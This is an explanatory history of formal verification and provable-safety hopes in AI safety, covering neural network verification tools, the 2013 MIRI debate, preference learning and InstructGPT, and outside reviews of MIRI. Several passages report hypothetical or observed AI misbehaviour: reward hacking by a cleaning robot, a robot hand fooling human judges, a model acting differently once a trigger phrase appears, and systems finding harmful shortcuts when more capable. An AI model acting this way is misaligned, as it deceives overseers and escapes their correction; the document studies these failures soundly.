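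Omohundro had worked on program proofs since 1977, when he studied with the AI pioneer John McCarthy. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro (2015) argued that people need a very convincing argument before they deploy an advanced AI, and that a rigorously correct argument is a proof. He wrote that an AI that had learned morality by reinforcement learning might be safe, but he didn't see how people could become sure enough of it.

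At DeepMind, verification research and long-term safety research were close but separate. Jan Leike, a researcher on long-term AI safety, helped with the 2019 post. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that promotes work on AI risk, introduced an interview with Kohli by distinguishing his research from that of colleagues on DeepMind's safety agenda, who studied agents' incentives, side effects and reward modeling. Kohli's colleague Chongli Qin presented the verification work to the effective altruism community, which funded much of the research on long-term risk.

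Seshia and colleagues cited the 2015 open letter and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper about accidents in machine learning, but their revised paper cites nothing by MIRI. In 2024, Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and Seshia wrote a paper with Bengio and others on what they called guaranteed safe AI.

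## Proving a property of a trained neural network

Seshia's and Kohli's groups wanted proofs about trained networks because tests miss failures. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) gave an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They gave a network that recognises handwritten digits an image of an eight and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard attack, which adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the network's error, found no mistake in 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. An exhaustive search then found an allowed image that the network classifies as a two.

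The property to prove is that, for every allowed image, the network scores "eight" higher than any other digit. Specifications for trained networks usually consist of a set of inputs and an inequality that the outputs must satisfy. The network's robustness radius at an image is the largest change for which the class provably stays the same. A complete verification tool either finds a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the inequality, or proves that there is none.

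Proving a property of a trained network is hard because its units can be on or off in so many combinations. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant. In the most common design, it then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to the result z, so it is on if z is positive and off otherwise. If every unit's state were fixed, the output would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and standard methods could quickly search for a counterexample. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

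### Splitting only when necessary

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that avoids examining most of these combinations. The algorithm describes each unit by two variables, b for the sum before the ReLU and f for the value after it, so the connections between layers are linear equations. The input region and the negation of the property become limits on the variables, and each unit adds the condition f = max(0, b).

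The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, changes the variables one at a time until all equations and limits hold. Reluplex does the same but also lets units violate their ReLU condition for a while. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two units with b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, and its output is f₁ + f₂. To find out whether the output can be 0.5 or more, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

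1. It sets every variable to 0. The output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5.
2. The output equals f₁ + f₂, so it raises f₁ to 0.5.
3. Now f₁ is 0.5 but b₁ is 0, which violates the ReLU condition, so it raises b₁ to 0.5.
4. This makes x equal to 0.5 and b₂ equal to −0.5. Since f₂ is 0, every condition holds.

The answer is yes, with x = 0.5, and the algorithm found it without assuming that any unit was on or off. In larger networks, repairing one unit often breaks another. Once the algorithm has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one case where the unit is on and one where it is off. Each split tightens the limits on other variables. If a unit's sum must lie between 1 and 3, for example, the unit is on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for the limits to determine the state of all the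 others.

No algorithm is likely to be fast for every network, because Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast general method for finding one would also solve many famous problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute this clause as

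1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + (1 − C))),

which is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. A last unit adds up the results for all n clauses. The list can be satisfied exactly when some input makes this total n, so anyone who could always answer that question quickly could solve 3-SAT quickly. A few extra units make sure that each input is very close to 0 or 1. The theorem concerns the worst case, and networks that engineers use may be easier.

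### Advice for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. The system's developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

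They checked ten properties, including these:

| Property, in simplified form | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proven for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If it is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proven for all | 8 hours |
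| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proven | 5 hours |
| If it is sufficiently far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proven | 50 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

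The counterexample confirmed a difference between the network and the original table that simulations had also shown, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. Another property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow, was false for 35 of 36 networks. This turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The specification was wrong, but the tool could only show that the networks didn't meet it.

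They also tested robustness at five inputs to one network. For one of them, no change of up to 0.025 in any input value alters the advice, but some change of up to 0.05 does. Proofs covering larger changes take much longer. At another input, the proof took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

None of this proves that the aircraft will not collide. A proof of that would also require a model of how aircraft move when they follow the advice, and Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work that had such a model. Reluplex also calculates with rounded numbers, and although they kept the rounding errors small, they could not guarantee that the errors would never produce a wrong answer.

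### Bounding a network with intervals

Interval bound propagation takes much less computation and ignores combinations of states. It starts with an interval for each input and calculates an interval for each unit, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the midpoint of the new interval is the weighted sum of the old midpoints. Its half-width is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The method then applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval.

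Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1, and the output is the first unit minus the second. Each input has midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.5, so x₁ + x₂ has midpoint 1 and half-width 1 and lies between 0 and 2. The ReLU doesn't change these bounds. The output has midpoint 1 − 1 = 0 and half-width 1 + 1 = 2, so the method gives it bounds of −2 and 2.

The true output is always 0. The intervals don't record that the two units always have the same value, so the method allows for one being 2 while the other is 0. Its bounds are always correct, but they may be too wide to be useful. Here the method can't prove that the output stays below 1, even though that is true. Unlike Reluplex, it gives no counterexample when it fails, so a failure doesn't show whether the property is true.

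### Training for tight bounds

Calculating the intervals takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, so developers can do it at every step of training. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on a weighted average of the ordinary error on an image and the error in the worst case the intervals allow, in which the correct class gets its lowest possible score and every other class gets its highest. They started with ordinary training on unchanged images, then gradually enlarged the allowed changes and increased the weight on the worst-case error to as much as half.

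This helps because many different networks can do the same job, and some are easier to bound. In the example with two identical units, a network that ignored both would also output 0, and its interval would be exactly 0 to 0. Training with intervals favours such networks. Gowal and colleagues tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Using intervals alone, they proved that the error rate was at most 8.21%. A solver that needed far more computation lowered this bound only to 8.05%. The best earlier method had proved a bound of 19.32%.

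The price is accuracy, and it rises with the difficulty of the task. Gowal and colleagues also trained networks on small versions of the photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with changes of at most 1/255 per pixel:

| Training | Correct on unchanged images | Correct under attack | Proven correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | 0% | – |
| On attacked images | 48% | 30% | – |
| With intervals | 16% | 9% | 6% |

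The network trained on attacked images did better in both tests, so someone who needed a working classifier would choose it, even though there was no useful proof about it.

Progress on this trade-off has been slow. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Gowal and colleagues proved that a network classifies about 32% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 8/255. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report about 35% for a recent network trained for provable robustness, which classifies about 57% of unchanged images correctly. With a limit of 2/255, a similar network classifies 84% of unchanged images correctly, and 66% of images are proved correct under any change within the limit.

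### The scale reached

Before Reluplex, tools for verifying neural networks could handle only networks with about 20 hidden units. By 2018, Gowal and colleagues had proofs for their ImageNet network, which has 1.8 million units and 8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools, began in 2020. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), its networks and specifications grew in size and complexity every year up to 2022.

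The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 tasks in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them. It combines splitting into cases with bounding each unit by linear functions instead of fixed numbers. In the example with two identical units, both are always on, so each equals x₁ + x₂ and their difference cancels to exactly 0. Two researchers at Stony Brook University took second place with a tool they built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The ACAS Xu networks are still among the tasks, but tools now get 116 seconds for each property instead of days.

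The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. But parameter counts can make the tasks look harder than they are. Some tasks for this network allow only a single pixel to change, and two other networks with more than 60 million parameters have only two and five inputs, respectively.

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify because they contain more complicated functions than the ReLU. The competition's two image-classifying transformers have about 70,000 parameters each. To make verification feasible, their designers cut the number of layers to two and three and replaced one standard component. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, over 1,200 times as many as the largest network in the competition and about 2.3 million times as many as the larger of the two transformers. Some openly released language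 models now have about a trillion parameters.

The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, but only one from the winner. They hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that another program can check. The seL4 developers already had such a proof for their kernel.

### What a robustness radius leaves out

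A robustness proof shows that a network gives an image and its near neighbours the same label, but not that the label is correct. For example, a useless classifier that gives every image the same label is robust within any radius.

The same is true of a network that takes actions. If a trained network controls the gates of the dam, a proof that small sensor errors never change its decisions is useful because a faulty or manipulated sensor could otherwise cause a flood. But like the tiling theorems, the proof holds whether the network's goal is good or bad.

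The ACAS Xu properties come closer to describing good behavior, because they specify the right advice for a whole range of situations. Engineers could write them down because the five inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. Text has no such quantities. One VNN-COMP benchmark includes a classifier that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The benchmark's designers generated many variants of each question and found the smallest box containing their numbers, and the tools try to prove that the classifier recognises everything in the box. Such a proof doesn't cover the language model or a wording that falls outside the box, and it doesn't show that a chatbot would answer the question truthfully.

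An AI system's goals matter most in situations unlike any that people have tested, but a robustness proof covers only inputs within some radius of one that somebody chose. A model could behave well on every ordinary request and differently once a particular phrase appears. Proofs around a million ordinary requests would all be correct, but none would cover a request containing the phrase.

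## The move to experiments on trained models, 2016–2022

In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser of MIRI met three visitors to discuss whether AI safety should depend on proofs. The visitors were Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist there. By 2016, Steinhardt and Amodei had co-written an agenda for studying AI safety by experiment, and Karnofsky was running a foundation that had reviewed MIRI's research and doubted its value.

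### Proofs or statistics

Everyone at the meeting agreed that a general AI would be much harder to predict than a Mars rover. According to MIRI's transcript, Amodei said they disagreed about how to respond. Yudkowsky wanted to try harder for formal guarantees, while Steinhardt wanted to think in statistical terms. Yudkowsky added that he didn't favor formal systems as people then used them, because logic describes the outside world badly. He wanted theorems about the AI's reasoning, so that the AI could use probabilities for the world without each rewrite of itself adding a separate risk of error.

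Steinhardt asked why a statistical guarantee wouldn't be enough. Yudkowsky said he trusted such guarantees for exactly what they cover. If 1,000 independent draws from a barrel produce no failures, the next independent draw from that barrel will fail less than one time in a thousand. But an AI's first action in the real world isn't a draw from the same barrel as its 10,000 earlier successes in simulation, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

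He gave the example of an AI that makes people smile. At first it can do this only by making them happy, so it passes every test. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it fills the universe with them.

Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, because an AI that confused happiness with a smile would understand the world too poorly to be dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would know the difference, but its programmers would be mistaken about its goal because they had seen only its behavior. He argued that failed predictions can correct an AI's wrong belief but not its wrong goal. Steinhardt pointed out that the world changes constantly, so any AI that works must already cope with change. This is a good reason to expect the AI to stay competent, but not to expect it to keep doing what its programmers meant.

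They also disagreed about AI built from machine learning. Muehlhauser thought the easiest route to general AI was probably a huge patchwork of learning programs, which would look very different from a system designed for safety from the start. Yudkowsky knew of no way to turn such a system into a Friendly AI. Steinhardt thought designers could add safety later with more technical work. Amodei said nobody fully understood how vision programs classify images, but doubted that this made an AI that used one dangerous.

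Yudkowsky accepted learned parts for perception but worried about ones that choose actions or change the system. This distinction is hard to apply to today's language-model agents, in which one trained network both interprets the input and chooses the actions. Yudkowsky also said that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt answered that they were "the hottest thing around".

Karnofsky agreed that people would have to solve some of MIRI's problems, but he thought they should do so later, in "the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI", rather than now by pure theory. According to the summary that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky replied that AI might by then be developing too fast for anyone to solve them in time. Amodei thought much of the disagreement was about transparency, meaning how easily people can look inside a system and see what it is planning. Yudkowsky agreed that if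 Friendly AI turned out easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason.

In January 2014, Steinhardt suggested to Muehlhauser a different way to interest researchers in AI safety, by pointing to the harm that badly engineered systems cause and to people's growing reliance on autonomous ones (MIRI 2014). Muehlhauser had once drafted a text along these lines, but some people were not excited by it.

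### Problems ready for experiments

Steinhardt and Amodei used this approach in 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful behavior that designers didn't intend. They thought that discussing superintelligence could lead to needless speculation, and chose problems that researchers could study on existing systems. They illustrated them with an office cleaning robot:

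- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but not lost phones, and people have time to answer only a few of its questions.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try different ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in a power socket.
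- **Distributional shift.** The robot uses methods that worked on factory floors in an office, where they do damage.

The work on side effects shows how this differs from proof. Weld and Etzioni gave their agent a list of things not to disturb. Amodei and colleagues objected that a robot can do damage in too many ways for anyone to list. They considered a general penalty for changing the environment, but a robot that minimizes all change would also stop other people from changing things. Designers could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can also do harm, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

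Another idea was to limit the robot's influence, as measured by a quantity from information theory. A robot that can only press a button or leave it alone has one bit of influence by this measure, even if the button cuts off power to a million homes. Amodei and colleagues presented these ideas as starting points for experiments and did not claim that any of them came with a guarantee.

Yudkowsky had illustrated the problem of distributional shift with the barrel. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes one method that gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions. Suppose 1% of a robot's training images show wet floors, and it misjudges 20% of those and 1% of the dry ones, for an average error rate of about 1.2%. If half the floors it meets at work are wet, each wet image should count 50 times and each dry one about half, which gives an expected error rate of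 10.5%.

A vision system's failure rate in rain can be estimated by giving extra weight to the wet images already collected. This works only if the right answer for a given image stays the same, which Amodei and colleagues say nobody can test in advance. The estimate is also unreliable with few wet images and impossible with none. Amodei and colleagues still hoped for statistical assurances about how often a system fails, and for systems that recognise when they are in unfamiliar conditions.

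"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) praised the formal verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system but noted that for modern machine learning, verification "is often not feasible". A year later, Reluplex made it feasible for some small networks. The 2016 paper described MIRI's work as more philosophical than its own and not much concerned with modern systems. It argued that studying practical problems was likely to be useful whichever risks turned out to matter, but it did not argue that MIRI's approach was wrong.

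### Christiano's case for "prosaic" AI

Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on the reflection principle, also co-wrote "Concrete Problems". In November 2016 he argued that alignment researchers should focus most on what he called prosaic AI, meaning AI that can do what people do and can be built by scaling up existing learning methods, without new ideas about how intelligence works.

Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance, of more than 10%, that people would build such an AI. Nobody knew how to align it. Reinforcement learning can train a system to maximize a reward that a computer can easily calculate, such as a company's profit, but he saw no ready way to train one to act on what people want. He also doubted that people would learn how just by building the AI. Since the learning methods already existed, he concluded that researchers could work on the problem almost as well in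 2016 as later.

Some people at MIRI thought that aligning such an AI was probably infeasible because it would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is hard to be sure a problem has no solution, since one would have to rule out every possible approach. He added that if this problem had none, people would need to know, because they would have to agree not to build such systems. This is a good argument for studying the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem can be solved.

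Christiano also had a more modest goal than MIRI. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he thought MIRI wanted to guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while he only wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as people were in when they built them. He expected prosaic AI to be easier to align than MIRI did, and he argued that AI might not be catastrophic even if one thing went wrong, because something else could still go right.

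### Learning what people prefer

A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested a way to train systems on goals that nobody can write down. Amodei and Legg were among the co-authors. The method repeats these steps:

1. A program that controls a simulated robot or plays a video game tries things out.
2. A person watches two clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better.
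3. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give each moment a reward that explains these choices.
4. The program learns to maximize the predicted reward, which leads to new behavior and new clips.

If R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the predictor assumes that the person prefers A with probability

e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

If two options have total rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is about 73%. The researchers also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the chance to about 71%. This noisily rational model treats human errors as random, so it can't separate a shared bias from a real preference.

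On simulated robot tasks, the method did nearly as well with 700 comparisons per task as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward. People judged less than 1% of what the programs did. Nobody had written a reward for backflips, but a one-legged robot learned to do them from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q\*bert the program didn't get past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were hard to judge.

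OpenAI described another failure when it announced the work. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the people judging the clips approved. The method did not need a written specification, but it relied instead on what people could see.

### InstructGPT

In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that predicts text but often doesn't do what users ask. For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, they hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to other requests, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model learned to write answers that the reward model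 scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the version that imitated the contractors. The researchers called the result InstructGPT.

Most of the requests came from customers of an early version of InstructGPT. On new requests, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of a same-size GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks where the answer should use only a given text, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

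InstructGPT wrote about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be toxic. It showed no significant improvement in bias. The contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, so their judgments were an imprecise standard.

These figures are evidence about average behavior on requests like those in the test, but they don't rule out much worse behavior on an unusual request. Even 3,000 harmless answers in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the model gives a harmful answer less than once in a thousand requests. At a million requests a day, that still allows up to 1,000 harmful answers daily. This limit would no longer hold if users started asking for different things.

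The off-switch theorem, a result about assistance games, is exact, but it doesn't apply to InstructGPT, which isn't uncertain about human preferences in the way the theorem requires. Preference learning, which was used to train InstructGPT, gave much weaker assurance, but about a product that people were using. It also made the product better, so companies had a commercial reason to work on it that they didn't have for the tiling theorems.

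### Outside assessments of MIRI

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky ran, reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, using five papers or results that MIRI chose from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the written work, with at least one outside reviewer for each paper. Two people reviewed an early presentation of logical induction. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk for the foundation, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

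The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The foundation compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's work on model polymorphism in the HOL4 proof tool, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have done. Most advisers didn't think solving MIRI's research problems was crucial for reducing the risk from AI. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

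The four advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah, had all co-written "Concrete Problems", so their judgment of which research mattered wasn't independent of the case for experiments. The outside reviewers' low opinion of the results was independent of it. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without more discussion than they had time for. By that reasoning, a bad review wouldn't count against MIRI's research, but a review of this kind couldn't show that the research was good either.

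The foundation decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead. It called its judgment of the agenda's relevance tentative, and wanted to support people who had worked on the problem for years when few others did.

In 2017, Dewey explained his doubts about MIRI's research on reasoning, decision theory and self-trust in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that such theory would apply to the advanced AI people build. Earlier theories of ideal agents, such as AIXI, had contributed little to the design of successful AI systems, and he saw no strong reason to expect MIRI's theory to contribute more. He was more hopeful about training AI systems to reason as people do, which was closer to Christiano's approach.

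*Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, an online discussion of his post, includes a reply based on an argument by Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind. The reply's argument is that the field should cover many assumptions about future AI, since nobody knows which are right, and that no other group was working from MIRI's. This is a reason to fund some of the research even if Dewey was right about the odds, but not a reason for most researchers to do it.

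Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. A respected machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, so Open Philanthropy saw a stronger case that MIRI's work might be extremely valuable. It remained sceptical on balance because of its advisers' opinions. In 2019 it added about $2.65 million over two years.

Supporters and critics of this research were often arguing about different claims. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguish four reasons for doing it: it might produce useful ideas as a by-product, clear up confused concepts, give a theory precise enough to build a safe agent from, or help predict how other AI systems will behave. Only such a theory would lead directly to a proof about a real agent. Dewey's doubts count strongly against the hopes for a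 precise theory and for prediction, but much less against the hope of clearing up concepts, which is less demanding.

### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI defended itself mainly on the second ground. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* had argued that designers need theory to build agents that behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers". In an online question session in October 2016, MIRI (2016) said its staff didn't generally think in terms of proving AIs friendly. They used proofs to find flaws in proposals, and thought the main difficulty was working out which properties an aligned system should have.

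Soares said there that he and Christiano disagreed mainly about how hard it is to align an AI without a correct theory of how it reasons abstractly. He was also more positive about MIRI's progress than the foundation was. A year earlier he had named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled with serious progress on any of them within five years. He thought logical induction was serious progress on two, perhaps three.

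By then MIRI was dividing its time between this agenda and a second one, about machine learning. Taylor (2016) describes eight research areas, some about giving a system the right goals and some about limiting the harm when people specify the wrong ones. Solutions had to work for systems much more capable than those of the time, so a safeguard could not rely on the system never discovering some fact. This was a higher standard than InstructGPT met, since OpenAI tested it only at its existing capabilities.

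MIRI also took up more programming, and it called 2017 a transitional year because its new projects relied much more on this work. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) presented the change as a new way to work on the same confusions, with software and experiments that should still give "theoretical satisfaction". He didn't say the earlier theory had failed. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) calls the aim "deconfusion" and mentions a decision not to publish new results by default.

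In December 2020, MIRI reported that Soares and Yudkowsky considered the research begun in 2017 to have largely failed, because they no longer saw enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main effort. This was the newer, programming-based work, not the agent foundations research that the reviewers had criticised. Since MIRI had published little of it, outsiders couldn't judge whether the ideas were wrong or MIRI had run out of ways to develop them. MIRI later turned mainly to policy and public outreach, which one reader of MIRI (2024) welcomed because technical alignment seemed very unlikely to succeed in time.

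### Did anyone need a proof?

In a 2019 online discussion, Rohin Shah, who had led the study on learning human biases, separated two claims that people often treated as one. He was unsure whether it would be irresponsible to build powerful AI without something close to a proof that it will be beneficial, but he disagreed that catastrophe is nearly inevitable without such a proof.

Shah gave the best argument he could for the second claim. It held that powerful AI would change the world so much that the result would be either very good or very bad. Because human values are easy to get slightly wrong, bad results would be far more likely, and only a proof could rule them all out. Shah said he would probably agree if people had to write down a utility function and give it to a perfect maximizer, but he thought there were many other ways to build an AI.

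A participant replied that nobody can expect to prove an AI beneficial, but that testing would probably fail too, because an AI's behavior might change suddenly once it was intelligent enough to understand its own training. The participant therefore considered mathematical analysis the best guide to what an AI would do. Shah expected smaller failures with the same causes to come first, so that people could understand and fix them. For example, an AI that works against people must at some point have learned that doing so is useful, and people could notice this. The other participant objected that a system may pursue a goal close enough to the intended one while it is weak, and find harmful shortcuts only when it becomes more capable.

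This is the disagreement of 2013 again. Shah said his argument wouldn't have been enough if he had wanted more than 99% confidence. He expected people to deploy advanced AI with less confidence than they should have, whatever researchers did, so he wanted research that would help in that case. This reasoning holds even if proofs would be useful, as long as the people who build AI won't wait for them.

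Another participant searched for someone who had made the second claim and found Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky. Like the slogan that Muehlhauser used a year later, the reply concerns proofs that an AI will modify itself stably, not proofs that it will be beneficial. The participant added that translating "this AI will be beneficial" into a mathematical definition is an informal step and easy to get wrong. The only check is for many competent people to look for mistakes in the definition. They could examine the AI's design instead, but a definition is shorter and so easier to check.

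### What remained of formal work

Researchers who trained models didn't drop formal methods entirely. In 2018, Christiano named verification as one of three ways to prevent a trained system from failing catastrophically on rare inputs. The others were adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Verification could in principle cover every input, but large networks were too hard to verify and nobody had a formal definition of a catastrophic action. In a later talk on the parts of alignment research, Christiano also included verifying the properties of advanced systems.

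Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, and there in 2022 he proposed something between a proof and a test. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the way mathematicians often estimate a quantity before they can prove anything about it. They treat two quantities as independent unless they know of a connection between them, and they revise the estimate if somebody points one out.

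Suppose a self-driving car crashes only if its pedestrian detector and its backup sensor fail on the same image, and each fails on 1% of images. Multiplying the two rates gives a first estimate that both fail on 0.01% of images. If someone then shows that both always fail in fog, and that 1% of images show fog, the estimate rises to 1%. A proof would have to rule out every connection between the two failures, including those nobody has thought of. A test of 1,000 images without fog would probably have found no joint failures.

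In the example with two identical units, interval bounds allowed for the worst combination of values. ARC's method would first treat the values as unrelated, then correct the estimate once somebody pointed out that they are equal. Either estimate could be wrong, so the method lacks the certainty of a proof, but it is meant to give useful estimates for networks too large to verify.

To apply this to a real network, a computer would need a general rule for turning such arguments into estimates. The rule would also have to handle misleading arguments, such as one that includes only the connections that make a system look safe. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties that a good rule should have and found that no existing candidate had them all. They left open whether any rule could accept sound arguments and reject spurious ones.

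## Whether cheaper proofs would have been enough

Most hopes for provable safety had stalled by 2022. One possible reason is that proofs took too much skilled labour, in which case AI systems that write proofs should revive those hopes. Another is that nobody could write down the specification and the world model, in which case faster proving would help much less.

Proof was not always the hardest part of the earlier work. The seL4 developers needed years of expert work to verify a small kernel, but the off-switch theorem takes only a few lines to prove. The hard question there was whether a real person and a real robot fit its premises. MIRI's staff also said that working out which properties to prove was harder than proving them.

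### Letting AI write the proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, made the strongest case that labour was the obstacle. They wanted advanced AI to consist of "proof-carrying code", which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Producing it takes four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task needs.
2. Write the specification.
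3. Write code that meets it.
4. Prove that the code does so.

Machine learning already did the first step better than people for many tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. They called writing the code and the proof "the two really hard steps", and expected AI to take over both.

They were optimistic because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a proof checker of only 300 lines. The search also becomes much easier if an AI can guess a useful intermediate result. Suppose a proof consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, so there are 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. If the AI can split the proof into two halves of 20 choices and check each separately, it has to search only about two million candidates.

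An OpenAI program proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020, and a program by researchers at Meta proved 82.6% in 2022. But mathematicians had already stated these theorems precisely, while someone who wants to prove that an AI is safe first has to write a precise statement to prove.

Tegmark and Omohundro didn't expect the deployed systems to be neural networks, whose inner workings they considered too messy to verify. They thought networks were valuable for learning, and that ordinary code could run the learned algorithm just as efficiently. An AI might write down what it knows as code, though they conceded that an AI able to do this may be so capable that the safeguard comes too late. Another AI could instead examine the trained network and extract its algorithm, but even if this worked, it wouldn't supply a specification.

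As in Omohundro's scaffolding strategy, limits on hardware come early in the plan. Chips would not run code without a proof, and machines that make DNA would not operate without one.

Tegmark and Omohundro argued from Gödel's completeness theorem that proving safety is the only guaranteed way to control a superintelligent AI. Under the theorem, every statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable AI might find.

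This is right for a digital machine that the axioms describe completely. For other systems, the axioms may allow a violation that can't actually happen. Suppose the axioms about the robot at the wall say only that it brakes at between 2 and 4 m/s². Nobody can then prove that it stops within 0.6 m from a speed of 2 m/s, even if the real floor is always dry. The theorem also puts no limit on the length of a proof, so a proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find.

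### How much cheaper proofs had become by 2026

In May 2026, Nora Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of a British research programme she directs, that AI agents could produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Her example was Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, which rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Among the works behind the programme, she also listed AlphaProof, whose developers reported Olympiad-level formal mathematics in *Nature* in 2025.

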